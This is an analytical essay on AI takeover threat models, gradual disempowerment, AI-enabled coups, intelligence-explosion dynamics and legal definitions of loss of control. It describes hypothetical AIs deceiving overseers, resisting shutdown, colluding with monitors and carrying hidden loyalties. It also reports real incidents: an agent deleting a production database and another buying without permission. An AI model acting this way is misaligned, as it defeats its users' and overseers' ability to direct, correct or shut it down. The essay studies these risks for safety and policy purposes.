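| **What failure looks like, part 2** | Gradual | Many | Inner | Influence-seeking AIs turn on people during a crisis |
| **Soft takeoff to a decisive advantage** | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | One AI pulls ahead of the others and defeats all opposition |

Clarke and Martin noticed that in the gradual scenarios, AI with worse goals could take over at a lower level of ability. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI systems try to make many measures of human welfare look good, so they can't easily harm people without making some of those measures look worse. Clarke and Martin think there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that such systems would leave some humans alone. The companies in the production web pursue only output, so they can start consuming the water and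 oxygen that people need as soon as nobody can stop them.

They also found that gradual scenarios need a different explanation from sudden ones. If an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful in a few days, a single mistake by its developers may be enough for a takeover. If the danger grows for years, the writer has to explain why people keep deploying AI after seeing it go wrong. The usual answer is that competition keeps companies and countries from stopping. A writer who drops the sudden jump therefore has to assume more about society, though less about technology.

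The number of AIs in control can also change over time. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that AIs might be able to merge, because they can copy one another and adopt a common goal. Companies run by AI could then combine much more easily than those run by humans. In a country that allowed this, one AI might come to run the whole economy and eventually become powerful enough to turn on everyone else. Christiano thought this added to the risk but didn't change the basic story.

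Scott Alexander considered how people would fare among many competing AIs in an essay on Astral Codex Ten, with help from Kokotajlo. He assumed the continuous but fast takeoff in Davidson's report, with no model far ahead of the rest. Three to ten companies might train their own large models. All copies of a model would probably share its values, so each model could form a faction. Alexander compared people to Native Americans, who often invited Europeans into their disputes in return for military help and ended up caught between rival European powers. Some factions might find it useful to protect human rights, much as minorities today defend one another's rights because they could be next. Kokotajlo gave people about a 5 percent chance of surviving under such an arrangement if their AI was misaligned.

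Alexander also described an amnesty for misaligned AI, in which a government could promise to give any AI that confessed its real goals some of what it wanted, such as its own data centre. An AI that expected to conquer the world would refuse, but one of millions of closely supervised systems might accept if it trusted people to keep the promise. So some safety measures might work only in a takeoff that produces many AIs of similar ability. Alexander expected the whole struggle to last three or four years, which would leave little time to negotiate.

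### What counts as a takeover

Kaj Sotala argued that none of the elements of the classic scenario (a superintelligence, an escape and a coordinated strike on humanity) was necessary. His 2016 post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, listed a gradual handover of the economy as one way for AI to gain a decisive advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposed a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*. An AI has one if it is powerful enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious damage on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An AI that could destroy civilisation but would be destroyed along with it has a major advantage but not a decisive one, because it could never rule the world.

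Such an AI might also be fairly stupid in most respects. Sotala thought that skill in one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, hacking or social manipulation, might be enough. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that his post summarises, suggests that these abilities could emerge anywhere between today's narrow systems and superintelligence. If so, the danger could begin before takeoff ends.

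Sotala also questioned the assumption that a misaligned AI would wait until it was sure to win. Suppose two AIs from different projects are both secretly preparing to take over. If one has a 10 percent chance of succeeding now, and expects its chance to fall to 5 percent because the other will probably strike first, it does better by acting now. In what Sotala called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems attack with little hope of success and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In his "gradual takeover", AIs eventually make all the decisions without attacking, because people and companies hand them one function after another.

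Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, used a much narrower idea in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He meant literal defeat, in which AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he explicitly excluded subtle manipulation. He did not think this required superintelligence, because enough human-level AIs might be able to defeat humanity.

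Karnofsky estimated that if the first human-level system arrives around 2036, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 1,000 times Google's workforce, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. People could still switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expected the copies to protect themselves by recruiting human allies, who could rent property and computers for them.

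Karnofsky argued, against people who trust in a balance of power, that what matters is the strength of all AIs compared with all humans. Ownership by different companies offers no protection if the AIs are willing to work together against people. That is correct, but Karnofsky asked readers to assume from the start that the AIs would coordinate, so his argument gives no reason to expect that they would. He discussed motive separately in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*

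In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra defined a full-blown AI takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". She imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. People reward Alex when its work looks good to them, so it learns to appear safe and to deceive them when deception earns more reward. Magma then deploys many copies of Alex. As the copies transform the world, people understand less and less of what the copies are doing, until the best way for Alex to achieve its goals is to seize control. If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it, Alex may only learn to wait longer before trying again.

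Cotra thought a takeover more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful models they could, this kind of training kept working as the models got larger, and companies took only basic safety precautions. In the story, decades of innovation happen within months, but Cotra chose this speed mostly for simplicity. Cotra expected slower progress, with many specialised models that learned over years of use, and thought the argument would still broadly apply.

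Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has changed his terms over time. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he put less emphasis than some earlier writers on sudden jumps, recursive self-improvement and one actor dominating the world. For his argument, the combined effect of AI systems' power-seeking was enough, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes his premise that this power-seeking will scale "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers all of humanity. In his 2024 notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he wrote of avoiding "a bad form of AI takeover". By 2025 he preferred "loss of control", because he thought "takeover" too strongly suggested a single coordinated effort.

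Carlsmith's "loss of control" is narrower than the policy term. It requires AIs that have "gone rogue", meaning they seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended. Loss of control occurs when such AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. The AIs may have different goals and may even be fighting one another. Deliberately handing power to AIs does not count, although it makes any later rebellion more likely to succeed.

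The definitions compare as follows. For Sotala, the answers describe his gradual takeover, since he gave no single definition.

| | Do AIs have to seize power? | Does one AI have to do it alone? | Is a decisive advantage necessary? | Do people have to die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clarke and Martin** | No | No | No | No |
| **Sotala** | No | No | No, a major one is enough | No |
| **Karnofsky** | Yes, by working together | No | Yes, for the AIs as a group | No, containment is enough |
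| **Cotra** | Yes, in an uprising or coup | No, many copies can | Yes, for the copies as a group | No |
| **Carlsmith** | Yes, but they need no common plan | No | No | No |

Whether the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes an AI takeover depends on the definition. Clarke and Martin count it as one even though no AI ever attacks. Karnofsky's definition of defeat excludes it if people lose their influence without force. In Carlsmith's sense, there was no loss of control if people knowingly gave the AIs their power, but there probably was if the AIs got it by deceiving and manipulating people on a large scale.

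### Decisive advantage as the extreme case

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith explained that many writers had started with a single AI that has a decisive advantage because this assumption makes the AI's decision easy to predict. An AI considering whether to go rogue has to weigh what it would gain, how likely it is to fail, how bad failure would be, and how much it dislikes the things it would have to do along the way.

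Suppose an AI values its ordinary work at 60, ruling the world at 100 and a failed rebellion at zero. It will rebel only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If it also dislikes lying and violence, and this lowers the value of rebelling by 20 points whether or not it succeeds, the chance must be above 80 percent. But if the AI can take over easily and in many ways, it is very unlikely to fail and can probably find a method it doesn't mind using. It would then rebel even if it valued its ordinary work at 99.

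Without such an advantage, showing that an AI would rebel requires looking closely at its options and motives, as well as showing that power would be useful to it. Carlsmith thought the classic discussion had neglected those options and motives. Their importance is somewhat encouraging, because it gives developers more ways to prevent a rebellion. They can make a rebellion more likely to fail, make ordinary work more rewarding or give the AI stronger objections to deceiving people, and no single measure has to be perfect.

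Carlsmith thought it "disturbingly plausible", but not at all certain, that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage after a fast takeoff. Like Christiano, he expected the first superintelligence to arrive in a world that slightly weaker AIs had already changed. Some of those AIs might be improving security at the laboratory developing it and monitoring it for signs of trouble.

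Carlsmith therefore treated the single dominant AI as an extreme example of *global vulnerability conditions*, in which people keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it, or because people succeed in restricting what the AIs can do. The threat may come from one AI or from many. Many AIs might coordinate, for instance if one that is supposed to monitor another instead helps it hide what it is doing. They might also rebel separately. In Carlsmith's example, one company's model goes rogue, people ask another company's model to help stop it, and that model then goes rogue for its own reasons.

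Carlsmith was fairly hopeful about preventing any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage, but he was counting on other powerful AIs to help. Relying on them makes the wider kind of vulnerability harder to avoid. If a laboratory uses a hundred slightly weaker systems to guard its superintelligence, the superintelligence may be unable to take over alone, but people then depend on those systems not to join it.

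## Gradual disempowerment and takeover by people

Carlsmith's definition of loss of control requires AIs that have gone rogue. Two works from 2025 describe how people could lose power even if AI does what it is told. In one, companies, governments and individuals hand their work over to AI until people have hardly any influence left. In the other, a few people use obedient AI to seize power over everyone else.

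### Why institutions serve people

The first scenario comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts it with the "abrupt takeover scenarios" that writers on AI risk usually discuss. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could permanently lose control without a sudden jump in AI ability and without any AI trying to gain power. Christiano's *What failure looks like* had described a similar scenario, but *Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to explain why institutions serve people.

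People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions need them. A company has to pay its workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and can't function if too many of them refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. AI that did the work better and more cheaply would remove this influence. It would also weaken the deliberate kind, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

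For over a century, about 60 percent of American economic output has gone to pay workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. If AI replaces workers, most people lose their wages, and with them most of their say over what companies produce. Competition makes replacing workers hard to resist, because a company that waits for a manager's approval may lose customers to one whose AI decides at once. Early signs could also be misleading. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI automates part of the work, then collapse before it automates the rest.

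Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things with one another could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of "Sydney", an unstable personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and another company's model could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This is fairly weak evidence that culture can persist without people, since people found Sydney entertaining and posted the conversations.

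The outcome could be mild or severe. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing in some ways but who have little power in the countries around them. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people can't afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

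### A state that no longer depends on wages

An imaginary democracy shows how the losses could reinforce one another:

1. Taxes on wages, and on what workers buy, supply 80 percent of the government's revenue. A policy that put half the workforce out of work would cost it about 40 percent of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed.
2. AI takes over most jobs. Wages now supply 5 percent of revenue, and most of the rest comes from taxes on a few AI companies. The government pays everyone a basic income. Ruining half of the remaining workers would cost it 2.5 percent of its revenue.
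3. The AI companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising. Citizens can still vote, but they increasingly get their news and political advice from those companies' systems.
4. AI replaces most police officers, soldiers and officials. Few people are left who could refuse an order, and automated surveillance can stop a protest before it grows.
5. The government decides to cut the basic income. Citizens object, but they have no work or taxes to withhold.

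The basic income in the second step solves an economic problem but creates a political one. People have lost their economic influence over the state and now depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and it is one of their main reasons for doubting that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He expects many people on a basic income to become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay them more would be their only way to get ahead.

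The best existing evidence comes from *rentier states*, which fund themselves with oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. They can be less responsive to their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Oil money doesn't always have this effect, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so a state that had automated those jobs would be freer to ignore its people than any rentier state has been.

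In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's conclusion but doubts that taxation is so important. He thinks governments look after people mainly because people can rebel or stop working. If he is right, the fourth step in the example is more dangerous than the second, because a government funded by AI profits but with a human army still has to worry about an uprising.

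### Outcome, intent and the word "gradual"

Under a definition based on outcomes, this is an AI takeover if AI systems end up making the most important decisions and people can't regain the power to make them. A definition that requires AIs to intend to take power would exclude it, because no AI in the example planned to do so. The title of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* uses "takeover" in this second sense.

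Clarke and Martin's definition is mostly about outcomes, but it also requires the AIs to have goals that are undesirable by human standards. Each AI in the imaginary democracy may be faithfully pursuing a goal that a company or ministry gave it. In that case, the definition applies only if an institution's harmful goal counts as the AI's own.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the scenario with three ways AI could disempower people, as described by the philosopher Adam Bales. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. By the fifth step, the imaginary citizens have clearly suffered incapacitation and probably disenfranchisement. Domination is harder to judge because the automated police exercise power over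 the citizens, but on a government's orders.

The word "gradual" can also mislead. Mowshowitz writes that gradual disempowerment "is a lot like 'slow takeoff'", meaning that both are slow only in comparison with the standard scenario. Either may take only a few years. He notes that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought gradual disempowerment could happen over perhaps five to ten years, and adds that people might lose their last chance to prevent it even sooner. He also quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away but put human extinction ten to twenty years away, because robotics is difficult.

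Gradual disempowerment could follow a fast takeoff, because the two are separate processes and can last different lengths of time. Suppose a company's AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week, stayed obedient and went on sale. Businesses and ministries might then take ten years to replace their staff with it. This would be gradual disempowerment after a takeoff that was fast even by Bostrom's definition.

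### Could owners, voters and AI advisers prevent it?

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the paper gave no real argument for expecting AIs to collude against people. He thought it far more likely that AIs in different countries and companies would keep one another in check forever. Mowshowitz replied that the scenario doesn't require collusion. The AIs can compete as fiercely as companies do now, and people lose influence because those who hand decisions to AI outcompete those who don't. He also doubted that checks and balances among AIs would protect people, since those among humans have done little for monkeys.

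Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, made a stronger objection. He accepted that people would stop earning wages, but pointed out that some would still own companies, land and computers. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If AIs earn wages, competition may push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them, since companies can quickly add more AI workers, and governments can tax whatever is left. Owners would also decide what culture to pay for. Davidson therefore expected extreme inequality among people, but not the disempowerment of everyone.

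Kulveit replied in the comments under Davidson's post that ownership is worth something only while a state enforces it, so relying on it makes people more dependent on the state. He added that owners may own the wrong things when technology changes quickly. The paper mentions English landowners, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so this example fits Davidson's forecast at least as well as Kulveit's.

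Kulveit's reply on culture was better. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but culture largely creates them. He pointed to anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have very little money. He thought they still influenced what Elon Musk believes, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. So an AI might not need to own anything to change what its owners want. Davidson replied that people would own the AIs that produce culture, so they could control those AIs' influence.

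Kulveit and Davidson also disagreed about whether aligned AI would solve the problem. Davidson argued that only a few dozen people lead the most powerful countries and AI companies. If AI did what its users wanted, superintelligent advisers could honestly warn these leaders that they were about to lose control. The leaders would have strong reason to listen and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Kulveit thought Davidson misunderstood how institutions work, because a president or chief executive often serves the organisation more than it serves them. A government's AI might be aligned to the state as a whole, and the officials in charge would then end up approving whatever it prepared. Or it might be aligned to the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

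Kulveit compared such officials to the British monarch, who no longer controls the taxes still collected in the monarch's name. A reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. The reader thought a similar history with AI would include violent takeovers in some countries, after which others surrendered peacefully. This objection is a serious problem for the comparison. Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's goals while they still could.

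Davidson then tried to write the most convincing version of the scenario he could. In it, people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. Politicians want AI that justifies their policies. Some people come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, partly because this belief excuses what they are already doing. By the time a disaster approaches, hardly anyone is using AI that would warn them. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected, but he still guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

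His story explains how good advice could exist without reaching the people who need it. Even advice that reaches them may not be enough. In Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud argues that even a perfectly aligned personal AI won't save its owner, because ordinary competition creates a race to the bottom. An adviser can tell a company's owner that everyone would be better off if companies kept people in charge, but a company that does this alone may go bankrupt. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that this competition could begin before AI works independently. Teams of people and AI might outperform people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well.

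But an owner who lets AI make every decision hasn't necessarily lost power. Davidson pointed out that he could compete by telling his AIs to make as much money as possible without consulting him, then spend the profits as he liked. The disagreement depends less on who makes the daily decisions than on whether people can still direct the results or change course later. Delegation may leave them better off if they can, but if they have meanwhile lost control of law, culture and military force, their ownership may be no more useful than the British monarch's.

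Voters could also respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses human-owned corporations through which AI agents could operate, suggests that voters might demand a ban on AI in critical sectors, a rule that AI-run corporations can grow only if they have a record of being trustworthy, or a requirement that developers vary their training methods so that AIs do not all share the same goals. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more generally that Kulveit and his co-authors consider only the feedback that makes disempowerment worse, not the feedback that could stop it. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks people would organise, fight and change their minds, possibly before the most powerful AI arrived. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' expectation that a bank will fail can make it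 fail.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest responses, including compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. A country that restricted AI would grow more slowly, so the most powerful economies might end up being those where people had the least influence. International agreements could prevent this, but Mowshowitz thinks it would be much harder to stop people using AI than to stop companies developing it.

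Davidson thought the gradual pace was a reason for optimism, because people would understand the problem better once it began and could use AI to help solve it. This is plausible in the early stages, when voters and workers still have leverage, but less so later, because the process takes away people's means of responding to it. In the imaginary democracy, the government has good reason to listen to its citizens at the second step but very little at the fifth. Jedlička's criticism suggests that a smooth, unopposed slide is less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the people who resist will win.

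### Coups with obedient AI

Davidson expected gradual disempowerment to leave power with a few people instead of with nobody. A few people might also take power deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Davidson's research organisation, Forethought, considers how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. It assumes AI that is better than top experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. It argues that with such AI, a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

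Today even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. The report's first risk factor is that a leader could replace these people with AI that has a *singular loyalty* to that leader. In one of its examples, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so in some situations the robots will follow an illegal order. The head of state may not have been planning a coup when the government bought the robots.

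The second risk factor is *secret loyalty*, in which an AI pretends to serve the public while working for someone else. Suppose a chief executive has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI. The executive tells it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation does the same to its successors. Years later the army buys robots that run on one of these later models. The robots pass every security test and then join a coup. No other person needs to know about the plan. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but this is far from showing that one could get through military testing.

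The third is *exclusive access*. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves, perhaps claiming that security requires it. They could use it to design weapons, hack into the army's robots or find weaknesses in the constitution. They might not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. Exclusive access also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange, because the people checking for hidden loyalties would have weaker AI than the people inserting them.

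Making AI more obedient doesn't remove this danger and could make it worse. If developers can align AI to any goal, they can align it to one person. Forethought suggests that a takeover by people could also lead to an AI takeover. If developers fail to align AI and don't realise it, someone may carry out a coup with AI that is only pretending to be loyal, and the AI may later take power from them.

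The report recommends that developers test their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that nobody directs enough of it to stage a coup. A determined leader could cancel some of these precautions, but Forethought thinks well-designed precautions could still reduce the risk to very low levels. This seems too optimistic if one company gets far ahead, because neither its competitors nor its inspectors would have AI good enough to check its work.

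### What a lead is worth

How far one company can get ahead depends partly on how AI progress accelerates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone follows the same growth path.

In the hyperbolic pattern described earlier, doublings take 12 months, then six, then three. If a rival follows the same curve three months behind, the leader is about 1.1 times as capable as the rival at the start, twice as capable after 21 months and four times as capable after 23.

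Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, ask where such acceleration could come from. They describe three feedback loops:

- **Software.** AI designs better training methods and other software, which produce better AI. Training a new model takes about three months, though developers can make some improvements to existing models much faster.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. Factories have to adopt the new designs and make enough of the chips, which takes many months.
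- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chip factories, including the mines and machines that supply them. Building a factory takes years.

They expect AI to automate software research first, because it requires no physical work and AI companies have all the data they need. Chip design would come next and chip production last. If the software loop is powerful enough, it could cause an intelligence explosion by itself. Otherwise, an explosion would also need the chip technology loop, or both that loop and the chip production loop.

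Automating a loop speeds up progress at first, but progress keeps accelerating only if twice the input brings more than twice the output. Davidson and a colleague estimate that doubling the research effort on software doubles the software's efficiency about 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Successive improvements would come faster at 1.2 but slower at 0.4. The evidence for acceleration is stronger for chips, where doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Chip production should accelerate too, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and they may also improve the design.

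The table gives the authors' rough estimates for each kind of explosion. The probabilities don't account for regulation, war or other human obstacles. Room for growth refers to *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

| Loops needed | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth | Who controls it | Where it would probably happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
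| **Software only** | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | The United States, perhaps a single company |
| **Software and chip technology** | About 75% | About 18 factors of ten | The same owners, with indirect influence for chipmakers and their suppliers | The United States with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| **All three** | About 90% | About 23 factors of ten, using energy available on Earth | All of these, plus much of industry, including mining, construction and energy | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

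A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced about as much progress as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software alone might therefore provide four such steps. A company that took them within months could do so on computers it already owned, without depending on a chip factory in Taiwan or a maker of chipmaking equipment in the Netherlands. Its rivals would have little time to catch up. Davidson and colleagues warn that the company's leaders might then use their AI to stage a coup.

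The slower explosions spread power more widely because they take longer and need more people to cooperate. If progress depends on new chips, suppliers can ask for something in return, and other governments can threaten to stop exports. A full-stack explosion, which needs all three loops, would favour countries that can build factories and power stations quickly. This may favour authoritarian governments, so spreading power among more countries wouldn't necessarily spread it among more people within them.

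A coup would not require a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think such a takeoff is now very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training takes months. But they consider it fairly plausible that a software explosion would take only months and then make the chip loops much faster. They also think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, compared with about every three months in recent years. In another of their scenarios, the software explosion stalls after about a thousandfold improvement, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories. The leader might lose its advantage during that wait, unless it had already used its AI to take power.

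A full-stack explosion is the least likely of the three to put one company in charge of the world, but it also automates the most work. By the end, AI and robots would run mines, factories and construction sites as well as laboratories. Power might be spread among hundreds of companies and dozens of governments, none of which would need many workers.

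## Loss of control in law and policy

Laws, government-backed reports and company policies mostly use the phrase "loss of control" where earlier authors wrote of takeover. The phrase describes what people can no longer do, so it can apply to an AI that malfunctions or that never sought power. It doesn't specify who or what holds power afterwards. Most official definitions would leave out a coup in which someone uses obedient AI to take over a country, because nobody loses control of the AI.

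The phrase also covers a wide range of harm. A California Assembly committee analysing SB 1047, a bill that did not become law, wrote of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". California's later SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires AI developers to report a loss of control that injures even one person.

### What the definitions require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The word "anyone's" excludes an AI-assisted coup, because its leader controls the AI throughout. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report.

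Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss-of-control scenario. The AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The second condition comes close to requiring intent, but it concerns only the AI's behavior, which could result from misalignment or from someone's instructions.

They also separate *active* loss of control, in which AI undermines people's efforts to control it, from *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Their chapter covers only the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts both under one definition and explicitly includes gradual disempowerment. A society that slowly handed its decisions to AI would therefore count as loss of control under the Singapore Consensus but fall outside the chapter's main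 discussion.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines the risk of loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", losing any one of these abilities counts as loss of control. The chapter lists deception and power-seeking among the possible causes but doesn't require either.

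The Code treats loss of control as a *systemic risk*, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. A risk is more serious if it is hard to reverse or "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations", but neither is required. The second feature is the closest that any of these definitions comes to takeoff speed, but it concerns how fast the harm arrives, and an AI that took 20 years to develop could still cause a disaster in an afternoon. The Code covers coups separately, by listing concentration of power among the risks that developers should consider.

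SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It does not define loss of control, but it uses the idea in two places with very different thresholds. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes the risk that a model will contribute to a disaster while "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer must report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, normally within 15 days. Even if nobody is hurt, it must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

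The words "single incident" exclude most gradual disempowerment, in which harm builds up over years through many small decisions. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it offers little protection against a government that uses obedient AI to increase its control legally.

Companies also use the phrase. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists loss of control as one of three risk areas in which AI abilities could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four risks as the EU Code: loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for systemic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from one incident. This is very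 close to California's measure of harm.

| | Must the AI intend it? | Must it be irreversible? | Must the harm be large? | Must it be fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bengio and colleagues** | No, but the AI must tend to undermine control | Yes, or extremely costly to reverse | Not by definition, but they focus on severe cases | No |
| **EU Code** | No | No, but this makes the risk more serious | Yes, with a significant impact on the EU market | No, but this makes the risk more serious |
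| **SB 53, catastrophic risk** | Unclear, since the law doesn't define "evading" | No | Yes, over 50 people or $1 billion | No, but it must come from a single incident |
| **SB 53, reportable loss of control** | No | No | No, one injury is enough | No |
| **Meta's stated scope** | No | No | Yes, "severe, large-scale outcomes" | No |

Two hypothetical cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, an AI copies itself onto thousands of computers around the world and can never be removed, but it harms no one. Bengio and colleagues would count this as loss of control, but SB 53's injury rule would not require the developer to report it. In the second, a hospital's AI ignores a shutdown command for ten minutes, and a patient dies before the staff disconnect it. The developer would probably have to report this in California if the model is large enough, but Bengio and colleagues would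 not count it as loss of control because the staff soon regained control.

None of these definitions requires rapid progress in AI. The hospital's AI might be no more capable than the one it replaced.

### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) worry in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that without a usable definition of loss of control, people will "cry wolf". If minor events get the same label as catastrophes, policymakers may dismiss the whole subject as speculation and miss the early signs of a real catastrophe.

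The playbook gives two examples of events that might get the wrong label. A coding AI deleted a company's entire production database after its user told it not to change anything. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without permission when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Read literally, the EU definition covers both, because the users could not reliably direct the AI. An American bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is broader. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which could describe a program that edits the wrong column of a spreadsheet.

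Journalists already use "loss of control" for incidents far less severe than the marginalisation of humanity. Harvey (2026), in *This Week in AI*, applied the phrase to a Meta agent that posted an unauthorised analysis of company and user data on an internal forum. Meta treated this as a serious security incident.

Stix and colleagues propose three categories:

- **Deviation.** An AI does something its users didn't want and causes some harm, but people can stop it easily and cheaply. The deleted database belongs here. Stix and colleagues don't regard this as loss of control.
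- **Bounded loss of control.** The AI causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually contain it. One of their examples is an AI that escalates a military conflict until both sides bomb each other.
- **Strict loss of control.** The harm is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

The categories depend on *severity*, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly, and *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. Stix and colleagues estimate both in dollars. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. This is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

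Stix and colleagues set such a high threshold partly because of how others write about loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which were detailed enough to estimate the cost. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction, and the other eight fell into the bounded category. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not normally refer to small events.

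This inference is fairly weak. People who write scenarios about AI risk usually choose disasters because disasters worry them, so the absence of small events from 12 stories is little evidence about what the phrase should mean. The better argument for the threshold is that a government needs some way to decide which events deserve a national response, and it already uses similar thresholds for floods and cyberattacks.

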